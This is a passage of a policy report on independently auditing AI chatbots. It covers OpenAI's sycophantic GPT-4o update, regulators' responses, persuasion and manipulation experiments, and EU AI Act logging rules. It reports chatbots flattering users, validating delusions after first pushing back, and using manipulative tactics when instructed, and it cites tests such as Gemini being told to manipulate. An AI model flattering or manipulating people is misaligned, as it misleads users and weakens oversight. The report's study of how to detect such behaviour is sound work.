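Measuring the harm the update did would require OpenAI's logs, and neither account estimates how many conversations went wrong. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If the update had encouraged one in 10,000 of them in a dangerous plan, that would have been 50,000 people.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when its metrics are good, to let some volunteers try new versions early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI would still write the tests, mark them and decide what to do about the results.

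### The attorneys general's letter

On 9 December 2025, 42 state attorneys general (2025), the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to 13 companies to demand further action. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and xAI, as well as makers of companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. The letter uses OpenAI's second account to explain how thumbs ratings can make a chatbot sycophantic. It also links chatbots to several deaths, hospital admissions for psychosis and sexual conversations with children, based mostly on press reports and a campaign group's work.

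The attorneys general made 16 requests. The eighth asks companies to do three things:

- submit their models to independent audits that state and federal regulators can review;
- carry out regular assessments of child safety and share them with auditors and regulators;
- let outsiders such as academics evaluate systems before release "without retaliation", and publish the findings without the company's approval.

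The third of these fits the GPT-4o episode best. An outsider could probably have found the flattery just by sending messages to the finished update for a few days. The right to publish matters because a company can ignore a private warning, as OpenAI overrode its own testers. Other requests by the attorneys general would also have helped. They wanted companies to publish safety results before a release, disclose which training changes they make after finding sycophantic outputs, and notify users who had received harmful ones.

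The letter, though, lacks much of the detail an audit would need. It defines a "delusional" output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, which would include every wrong date and misquoted statistic. It sets no maximum rate of sycophancy, and it doesn't specify who would choose and pay the auditors or whether they could see training records and logs. Evaluation before release would also be difficult in practice. A company that updates its chatbot every couple of months would have to give outsiders time with each version, including any it considers minor, as OpenAI considered the April update.

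The letter was not legally binding. The attorneys general warned that the companies might already be breaking laws on consumer protection, defective products and children's privacy, and asked them to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026.

### What the companies did

The companies' first replies contained no commitments. Friedman (2025) reported in *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* that OpenAI was reviewing the letter and Microsoft declined to comment, while Google and Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, had not responded.

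On 9 January, a week before the deadline, OpenAI did come out in favour of audits, but by joining Common Sense Media (2026), a child advocacy group, in backing a California ballot measure called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The two had been promoting rival measures. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*, OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored in 2025, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that October.

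In June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI for documents about its activities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). In October eight states, five of which had signed the letter, sued the company in their own courts. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young people, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August.

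The courts have not yet ruled on these allegations. But a state that sues can ask a judge to order the release of internal documents and conversation logs, which the academics and auditors in the earlier cases could not do.

### California's audit law

The ballot measure would have required yearly independent audits. Companies would have reported them to California's attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). Common Sense Media's original version would also have let private citizens sue, but the joint version dropped this provision.

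The California legislature passed SB 1119 before the November election, and Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. The law limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). OpenAI supported the law.

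The law also makes audits mandatory. The bill summary in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* lists a yearly assessment of risks to children and an independent audit of the operator's compliance. The governor's office calls this the country's first requirement for independent child safety audits, according to TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16*. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that separate California laws set standards for independent audits of AI more generally.

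Adam's Law meets only part of the attorneys general's request. Its protections are for children, although Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that an operator must either determine every user's age or give everybody the protections meant for minors. The audit reports are also confidential, which lets an auditor describe a weakness without teaching anyone to exploit it. But Holznagel, Albert and others found the failings of the EU audits by reading the published reports and seeing what the auditors had skipped. Nobody outside government will be able to do that in California unless a report leaks.

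Federal policy may be one reason for the focus on children. The week of the letter, President Trump signed an order directing a task force against state AI laws that his administration considers too onerous. Inside Investigator notes that the order makes an exception for child safety.

### Rival laboratories test each other

In the summer of 2025, before any law required it, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different kind of outside check by running safety tests on each other's models. Each published its results in August. Competitors have the skill and computing power that most auditors lack, and neither company was paying the other to do the tests.

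Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) describes tests in which an AI agent played a user in long conversations and another model helped judge the replies. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All except o3 showed some sycophancy. In the worst cases, which came mainly from GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, the chatbot validated the beliefs of simulated users who seemed to be delusional. It often began by gently disagreeing and suggesting that the user seek help, then gave way after a few more messages.

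Because of that pattern, a test with one question and one scored answer would record the gentle disagreement and pass the model.

Anthropic deserves credit for reporting a serious fault in its own best model, but the exercise was still far from an audit. The two companies chose their own tests, had no agreed standard for passing, and warned against exact comparisons because each knew its own models better. They examined models already on the market, so the exercise could not have stopped a release like the one in April. Rivals also share some interests, such as avoiding strict regulation, and either company could have declined to take part. Both have since replaced all the models they tested.

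### What conversation logs add

A scripted test can find only the harms that its author thought of. OpenAI admits that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Test questions written the year before would have reflected the older habits. Chat logs record what people actually ask, how long they persist and what they have told the chatbot about themselves.

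Anthropic used its logs to study whether Claude might be "disempowering" people. *Who's in Charge?*, published by Sharma, McCain and colleagues in January 2026, examined about 1.5 million conversations from a single week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service. The team divided disempowerment into three kinds of harm: distorting someone's beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements with Claude's, and leading them to act against their values. Claude classified the conversations, and the researchers compared its labels with human ones.

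| Potential harm | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Distorted beliefs often came from sycophancy, as when Claude enthusiastically confirmed a user's speculative theory. The rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

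Audits need large samples to detect rare harms. At a rate of one severe distortion of beliefs per 1,300 conversations, a random sample of 500 conversations has a 68% chance of containing none, because (1 − 1/1,300)⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.68. At the same rate, a service with ten million daily conversations would produce more than 7,000 such cases each day.

The study also bears on the cause of the April failure. Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than usual. Ratings were lower than usual when people showed signs of having acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs kept giving good ratings. A company that trains on these ratings, or judges a release by them, is therefore likely to miss the users who have been misled most thoroughly.

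These figures measure the potential for harm more than actual harm. The researchers could not see what anybody did after closing the chat, and a conversation that looks alarming may have been fiction or a joke. The sample covers one company's users in one week. Anthropic also chose the study's definitions, owned the data and used its own model as the judge, so the study is internal research by this report's definitions, even though its findings are unflattering.

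### Comparing rates of sycophancy

Published rates of sycophancy vary widely because they measure different things. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI reported sycophantic answers to 14.5% of its test prompts for GPT-4o and 5.2% for the main version of GPT-5. It had designed those tests after the April failure, and their results are a poor measure of how often ordinary users encounter flattery. In a preliminary measurement of real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI did not report the GPT-4o rates used for that comparison.

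*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading chatbots endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody. A chatbot could do well on OpenAI's test and badly on this comparison with humans, since it can agree that a user was right to lie to a friend without saying anything false or giving extravagant praise.

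All these figures describe models that companies have since replaced. To find out whether chatbots are becoming less sycophantic, an auditor would need to repeat the same test, with the same definition of sycophancy, on each new version. Companies can do this whenever they want, but outsiders can test old versions only while they remain available.

### Privacy and the logs

Only the company has a full set of conversations, and there are good reasons not to hand them to an auditor. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. Deleting names is weak protection, because a few details about someone's job and family may identify them.

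Anthropic addresses this by having software do most of the reading. Its tool Clio, introduced in 2024, has a model summarise each conversation without identifying details, groups similar summaries and discards groups that involve too few people. Staff then see the remaining groups. An outside auditor could work in the same way, by writing a question for the company to run on its own computers. The academics in Meta's 2020 election study did something similar when they watched Meta's researchers run code on a shared screen.

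The auditor would then have to trust the company's software. To check it, the auditor could test whether it correctly counts invented conversations whose labels the auditor knows. The auditor could also ask some users for permission to read their chats in full and compare a person's judgement with the software's. Volunteers may differ from other users, but their chats would at least show whether the software misses obvious cases.

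Character.AI's bankruptcy shows the danger of keeping chat logs at all. In November 2026 the company planned to auction its platform along with the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office. Forty-two attorneys general objected. After a buyer won the auction in early December, the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it would not transfer the data of users under 18. The buyer will get the adults' conversations if the court approves the sale.

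## Measuring how far chatbots change people's minds

To find out whether a chatbot changes what people think, an auditor has to question them before and after they talk to it. Sycophancy tests score only the chatbot's answers, and even complete conversation logs end when the user closes the chat. Researchers now run before-and-after studies with tens of thousands of participants. These studies mostly need only black-box access, so an outside auditor could use the same method.

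### The test, step by step

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed one version of the test with academic partners. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, describe the steps in a study that *Science* published in December 2025:

1. Each participant reads a political statement, answers three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and explains their view in writing.
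2. A computer assigns participants at random to a treatment group or a control group.
3. The treatment group talks to a model that has instructions to win them over to one side. The conversation lasts between two and ten exchanges. The control group has no persuasive conversation.
4. Everyone answers the same three questions again.
5. Some participants come back a month later and answer them once more.

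The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average scores after the conversation. Suppose both groups start at 50, the treatment group ends at 61, and the control group ends at 52. The effect is 9 points, not 11, because people in the control group moved by 2 points without hearing any argument. They may have thought about the question a second time.

Detecting small effects requires large samples. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16σ²/δ² people, where δ is the smallest effect worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of the answers after adjusting for each person's first answer. If σ is 20 points, detecting a five-point effect requires about 256 people in each group, and detecting a one-point effect requires about 6,400.

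The researchers write the model's instructions, so the test measures what a model can do when told to persuade, but it can't show whether a company has told its chatbot to do so. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). To find out why, an auditor would have needed Grok's system prompt and training records.

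### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. The most persuasive standard model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points. Talking to GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model.

Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by 27%. The average gains from each method were smaller:

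| Change | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of only telling it to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Picking the most persuasive of several possible replies, in open models | 2.3 points |
| The same method in commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Ten times as much computing power for the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 points |

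The researchers had the chatbot write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, then chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Audits that covered only the largest companies would miss models like this one.

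The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points, about three points less than the March 2025 version. The two versions were probably the same size, and the difference came from later training. An auditor would therefore have to repeat this test after each update, just as they would a test for sycophancy.

The team used AI to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and rate their accuracy. On a sample, the AI's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

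The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, not the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

How far a chatbot changes people's minds also depends on the subject. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a separate experiment with more than 2,000 people in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. People probably hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about most policies.

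### Newer models, expert rivals and real actions

Companies have since replaced most of those models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against human persuaders. The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. After being coached on how the AI had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

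The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and pace, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

Participants' sense that a persuader had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. User ratings are therefore a poor guide to accuracy, as they are to sycophancy.

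People can change their answer on a 100-point opinion scale without giving anything up, so some experiments also measure what they do. In the contest with canvassers, each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

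Different methods worked best for changing opinions and for getting petition signatures. Telling the chatbot to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but ranked last of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two effects, but they compared only 15 conditions in one study and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Still, an auditor who measured only opinions could easily overlook a model that was good at mobilising existing supporters.

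### The sceptical case

The main objection to these experiments is that people rarely give a subject this much attention elsewhere. Researchers pay participants to discuss it with a chatbot that is trying to persuade them, whereas most users never raise a given political issue. The effects also fade. A month after the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the contest with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

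Velez and colleagues tested the objection by building their own chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruiting 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. Participants could talk about whatever they liked. After four weeks, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

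Over eight weeks, opinions in the covert group moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions in another group by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point in the covert group, which could be chance, and by 21 points in the other. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to encourage it.

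Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. If the instruction had no effect on people whose chatbot never mentioned basic income, its effect on the other 60% was about 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or 0.057 standard deviations. That is less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument. The team also asked everyone about basic income each week, which may have made people stick to their earlier answers.

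This is the best evidence so far that a company would struggle to shift opinion by slipping a view into ordinary chats. It is less reassuring about people who bring up politics themselves, or about the campaigns that reportedly use AI to text with voters, because those conversations are about politics from the start.

Participants in the 2025 experiments could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they averaged seven, so their attention was not entirely forced. An effect that lasts for months is also hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they want to hear. It is still unknown whether repeated full conversations would produce a larger and more durable effect.

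### Separating manipulation from persuasion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason. The study measures how often a model attempts manipulation separately from how often people change their minds. An attempt can wrong someone even if it fails, and a change of mind can come from a good argument as well as a dishonest one.

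The team tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious to avoid real harm. About a third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments. Another third talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option and was told not to deceive. The rest talked to Gemini when it had the same kind of goal but was explicitly told to use manipulative tactics.

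The table gives the share of people who began on the opposite side and switched, as a percentage of all who began on that side. The percentages were calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios.

| Subject | One-sided cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

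An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and maligning other groups. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. The instructions made no statistically significant difference to switching (49% with them, 46% without), but they did make a difference on health.

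Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, and those that maligned other groups tended to produce more. These correlations are weak evidence about which tactics work, because Gemini may, for instance, have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

Results varied by country, and participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Gemini also did much better on investment than on health, perhaps because its safeguards made it repetitive on medical subjects, or because the health cards, which looked like customer reviews, were unusually convincing. Testing one subject in one country would therefore give an auditor a poor basis for a general conclusion.

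Counting tactics is difficult too. The AI judge was correct about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on borderline replies. On a small sample of these replies, experts and laypeople agreed with each other no better than chance. Another judge could therefore produce a figure quite different from 8.8%. The evaluation was also internal, since DeepMind was testing its own company's model.

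### Setting a pass mark

An audit has to judge how a model persuades as well as how much. If a regulator failed every model that could move opinions by more than ten points, it might fail a chatbot that used sound evidence to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite. The regulator would also pass a chatbot that tried to frighten people and only put them off.

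The methods used by Britain's AI Security Institute and DeepMind would work better together. DeepMind's eight tactics include false promises but not false statements in general, so a model that invented statistics but used none of the tactics could get a good score. The Institute's accuracy check would catch the invented statistics, but not a model that used true facts to make somebody feel guilty.

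An auditor could add a third group whose chatbot may use only facts checked beforehand. If the unrestricted model persuaded people no better than the restricted one, its persuasiveness would not depend on its false claims. Those claims would still count against the model, because people would come away believing them.

Selective use of true claims is harder to judge. A model could make 37 true claims for one side and none for the other. Debaters do this openly, but a user may take a chatbot for a neutral adviser. Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion has transparent goals. Gemini hid its goal, so it failed that standard even without instructions to manipulate. Their count of tactics does not include hiding a goal.

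Telling users a chatbot's goal might help protect them from its influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after test to check whether a warning protects people. In one of its studies, some participants also learned the goal of the specific model they were about to talk to. An auditor could test a company's warnings in the same way.

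### What developers' frameworks require

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they look for and how they will respond. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold concerns models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The definition doesn't specify how large a change counts as substantial. It also concerns misuse of the model, so it is poorly suited to cases where a company steers its own chatbot to influence people.

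DeepMind kept manipulation on the list in version 3.1, published in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls that version an improvement but criticizes it for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

Persuasion was one of four risks in the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and models acting autonomously. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the version that dropped persuasion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, quotes the company's reasons, which were that persuasion did not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The commentary finds these reasons unconvincing.

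OpenAI has since addressed manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework sets out three tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company argues that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing the model beforehand.

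This argument has some merit, because the experiment on basic income suggests that a chatbot's influence depends heavily on how people use it, which a test before release cannot show. But OpenAI's monitoring does not cover open models that people run themselves. An auditor could check whether OpenAI does the monitoring it describes, but could not fail a model for being too manipulative, because OpenAI has not said what level of manipulation would be too high.

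## Logs and technical documents under the EU AI Act

An auditor needs a company's records to find out whether the company has told its chatbot to persuade people. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, will require companies to keep such records for some systems from December 2027.

In an invented example, a firm with 40 employees sells political parties a chatbot that exchanges text messages with voters and argues for their candidates. The firm rents the underlying language model from a larger AI developer. Under the Act, the firm is the chatbot's provider, or maker, and a party that uses it is a deployer.

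### Which systems the election rules cover

Annex III of the Act, reproduced online in Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*, lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 8(b) covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. The canvassing chatbot clearly falls under point 8(b).

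A feed or a general chatbot usually does not count as high-risk, even if it shifts votes, because the Act covers only systems "intended" to influence voting. The definitions in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an archived copy of the 2024 text, define a system's intended purpose by what its maker says in instructions, sales material and technical documents. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of the largest social networks to the high-risk list, but the final law left them out.

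A party that uses a general chatbot to win votes becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The original developer must then supply documents and technical access, unless it had clearly prohibited turning the chatbot into a high-risk system.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties on high-risk systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The firm could therefore launch its chatbot in November 2027 and avoid the duties as long as it did not significantly change the design. Chatbots usually change often, but lawyers could dispute whether a new system prompt is a significant change of design.

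### What the maker must document and log

Article 11 requires the maker to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. For the canvassing chatbot, the most useful items would be:

- what the system is designed to optimise for, with the main design choices and the reasons for them;
- where the training data came from and how people labelled them;
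- the tests before release, with dated and signed reports;
- known limitations, foreseeable side effects and risks to fundamental rights;
- changes made over the system's life, and the plan for monitoring it after release.

If the firm had trained the chatbot to maximise the number of voters who promise their support, it would have to say so in the documents. Small and medium-sized companies may supply the information in simplified form. An auditor may therefore get less detail from a start-up than from a large developer, although experiments have shown that a small model can be about as persuasive as a much larger one.

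Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the article, these logs must help to identify new risks or substantial changes to the system, let the maker monitor it after release, and let the deployer monitor it in use. But the Act specifies what a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The maker would decide which events in a conversation with a voter were relevant.

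| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents (Article 18) | Maker | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Logs under the maker's control (Article 19) | Maker | 6 months |
| Logs under the deployer's control (Article 26) | Deployer | 6 months |

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the retention period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially data protection laws, may change it. Six months is short for an election. If the chatbot texted voters in March and researchers raised concerns in October, the firm might already have legally deleted the messages.

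The records would also be split among three organizations. The firm would hold the system prompt and the conversations, the developer of the language model would know exactly which version had answered, and the party would have the list of voters. The Act requires the firm and the developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply.

### Who checks

Notified bodies are independent organisations that EU states appoint to assess products. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, makers of high-risk systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include hiring, education and elections, follow a procedure "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". This contradicts Verma and colleagues, who write that notified bodies audit high-risk systems in fields such as hiring and education before deployment. Of the systems in Annex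 III, only biometric ones, under point 1, may need a notified body, mainly when the maker has not fully applied official standards. The 2026 amendments changed a different paragraph of the article, not this rule.

The firm would therefore assess its own chatbot. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the maker verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares its technical documents with the rules for high-risk systems, and checks that its design process matches those documents. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), a comment by a network of pro-democracy organisations, correctly describes high-risk systems as allowed on the EU market only after a risk assessment, which for this chatbot would be an internal audit.

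Authorities can still investigate. A national regulator would supervise the firm. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises chatbots whose developers also built the underlying model, and AI built into very large platforms. The European Union's amendments let the Office enter business premises, order a company to explain its system and give access to it, stop the company from deleting records, and appoint independent auditors. The Commission can also change Article 43 to require notified bodies to assess election systems.

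The yearly outside audits under the Digital Services Act would separately cover an election system inside a very large platform. The 2026 amendments call those audits, together with the platform's own risk assessment, the "first point of entry" for assessing such a system. Auditors tend to give no opinion on risks under investigation, so an audit could leave out an opinion on the election system's risks if they were being investigated.

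The AI Act gives researchers and journalists no right to see the records. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, contrast this with the Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers a way to get platform data. They want the AI Act to provide similar access, at least for high-risk systems.

### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 bans some uses of AI. It has applied since February 2025 and covers feeds and general chatbots as well as high-risk systems. To show that a company broke the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a), an authority has to prove every element in this table.

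| What the authority must prove | Records that could help |
|---|---|
| Someone put the system on the EU market, put it into service or used it | Contracts and release records |
| The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | System prompt, training goals and conversation logs |
| The aim or effect was to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Design documents and staff messages for the aim, experiments for the effect |
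| People took a decision that they would not otherwise have taken | A randomised experiment with a control group |
| This caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to | Complaints, incident reports, medical or financial records |

If a system prompt instructed a chatbot to give supporters of a rival party the wrong polling date, the prompt would be good evidence of both deception and aim, and the logs would show who received the message. Proving that the message kept people from voting would require comparing them with similar voters who never received it.

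The fourth element, a changed decision, is much harder to prove with ordinary persuasion. When Google DeepMind told its Gemini model to use manipulative tactics in conversations about public policy, the model used them more often but did not change significantly more minds. An authority could have proved that the model used manipulative tactics, but probably not that they changed anyone's decision. The Act accepts an aim instead of an effect for the third element, but read literally, it still requires the manipulation to cause a decision.

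The word "purposefully" is also open to dispute, since sycophancy, for example, can arise without anyone planning it. The harm requirement may be an even bigger obstacle to applying the ban. The Act's preamble mentions damage to physical health, psychological health and financial interests in particular, and a changed vote is not clearly any of these. The ban might therefore not apply to a canvassing chatbot that deceived people about a candidate.

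### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

If the language model that the firm rents is among the most capable, its developer has separate duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Union's amendments, codes of this kind create no presumption that a signatory obeys the law, although developers may rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate.

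The code lists four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Signatories should also define measurable tiers for each of the four risks. OpenAI's framework has no tiers for manipulation, which appears inconsistent with the code.

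Signatories must normally have qualified outside evaluators test a model for these risks, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the outside testing if they show that the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed, or if they search early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call, and find none.

Both exceptions could matter for manipulation. OpenAI regarded its flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 as routine, and a developer in that position might well argue that its new version was as safe as the old one. Qualified evaluators may also be scarce, since persuasion experiments can need thousands of participants.

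### What a useful log contains

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, finds that current logs focus on inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions, errors and the like. It argues that they miss failures in how people and AI work together, such as confusion over who was supposed to check something. The canvassing chatbot's log should therefore also record whether a campaign worker read, edited or approved a message. For an audit of influence, a good log would include the following:

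| | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Ranking model and code | Language model and safety filters |
| Input | Candidate posts, and the data about the user that the ranking used | The user's message, the earlier conversation, and any stored memories |
| Instructions and settings | Weights and filters | System prompt, and the setting for randomness |
| Steps in between | Predicted probabilities and scores | Searches, use of other software, and filter decisions |
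| Output | The posts shown, in order | The full reply |
| Changes | Who changed which setting, when and why | The same |

With the weights and predictions, an auditor could recalculate the score of 1.55 that put the jibe about cyclists first in the invented feed. If the log contained only the final order, the auditor could not tell whether the jibe ranked first because of the weight on replies or because of the model's predictions.

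Logging all this for every feed would take a lot of storage. Suppose a platform considers 1,700 posts for each feed, makes 20 predictions about each post and stores each prediction in two bytes. The predictions for one feed then take up 68,000 bytes. If 100 million users open the feed ten times a day, the predictions alone take up 68 terabytes a day. Keeping full records for one feed in a thousand cuts this to 68 gigabytes, and the platform can still record every change to the settings.

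Even with a complete log, an auditor cannot tell why the model estimated a 10% chance of a reply, or whether a voter believed the chatbot's message. If the firm has also saved the model, the auditor can rerun a logged conversation with one line of the system prompt changed and see how the chatbot's reply differs.

### Making logs tamper-evident

A company under investigation might be tempted to edit its logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) that Article 12 requires logs but does not require them to be tamper-evident, that is, kept so that any later change can be detected.

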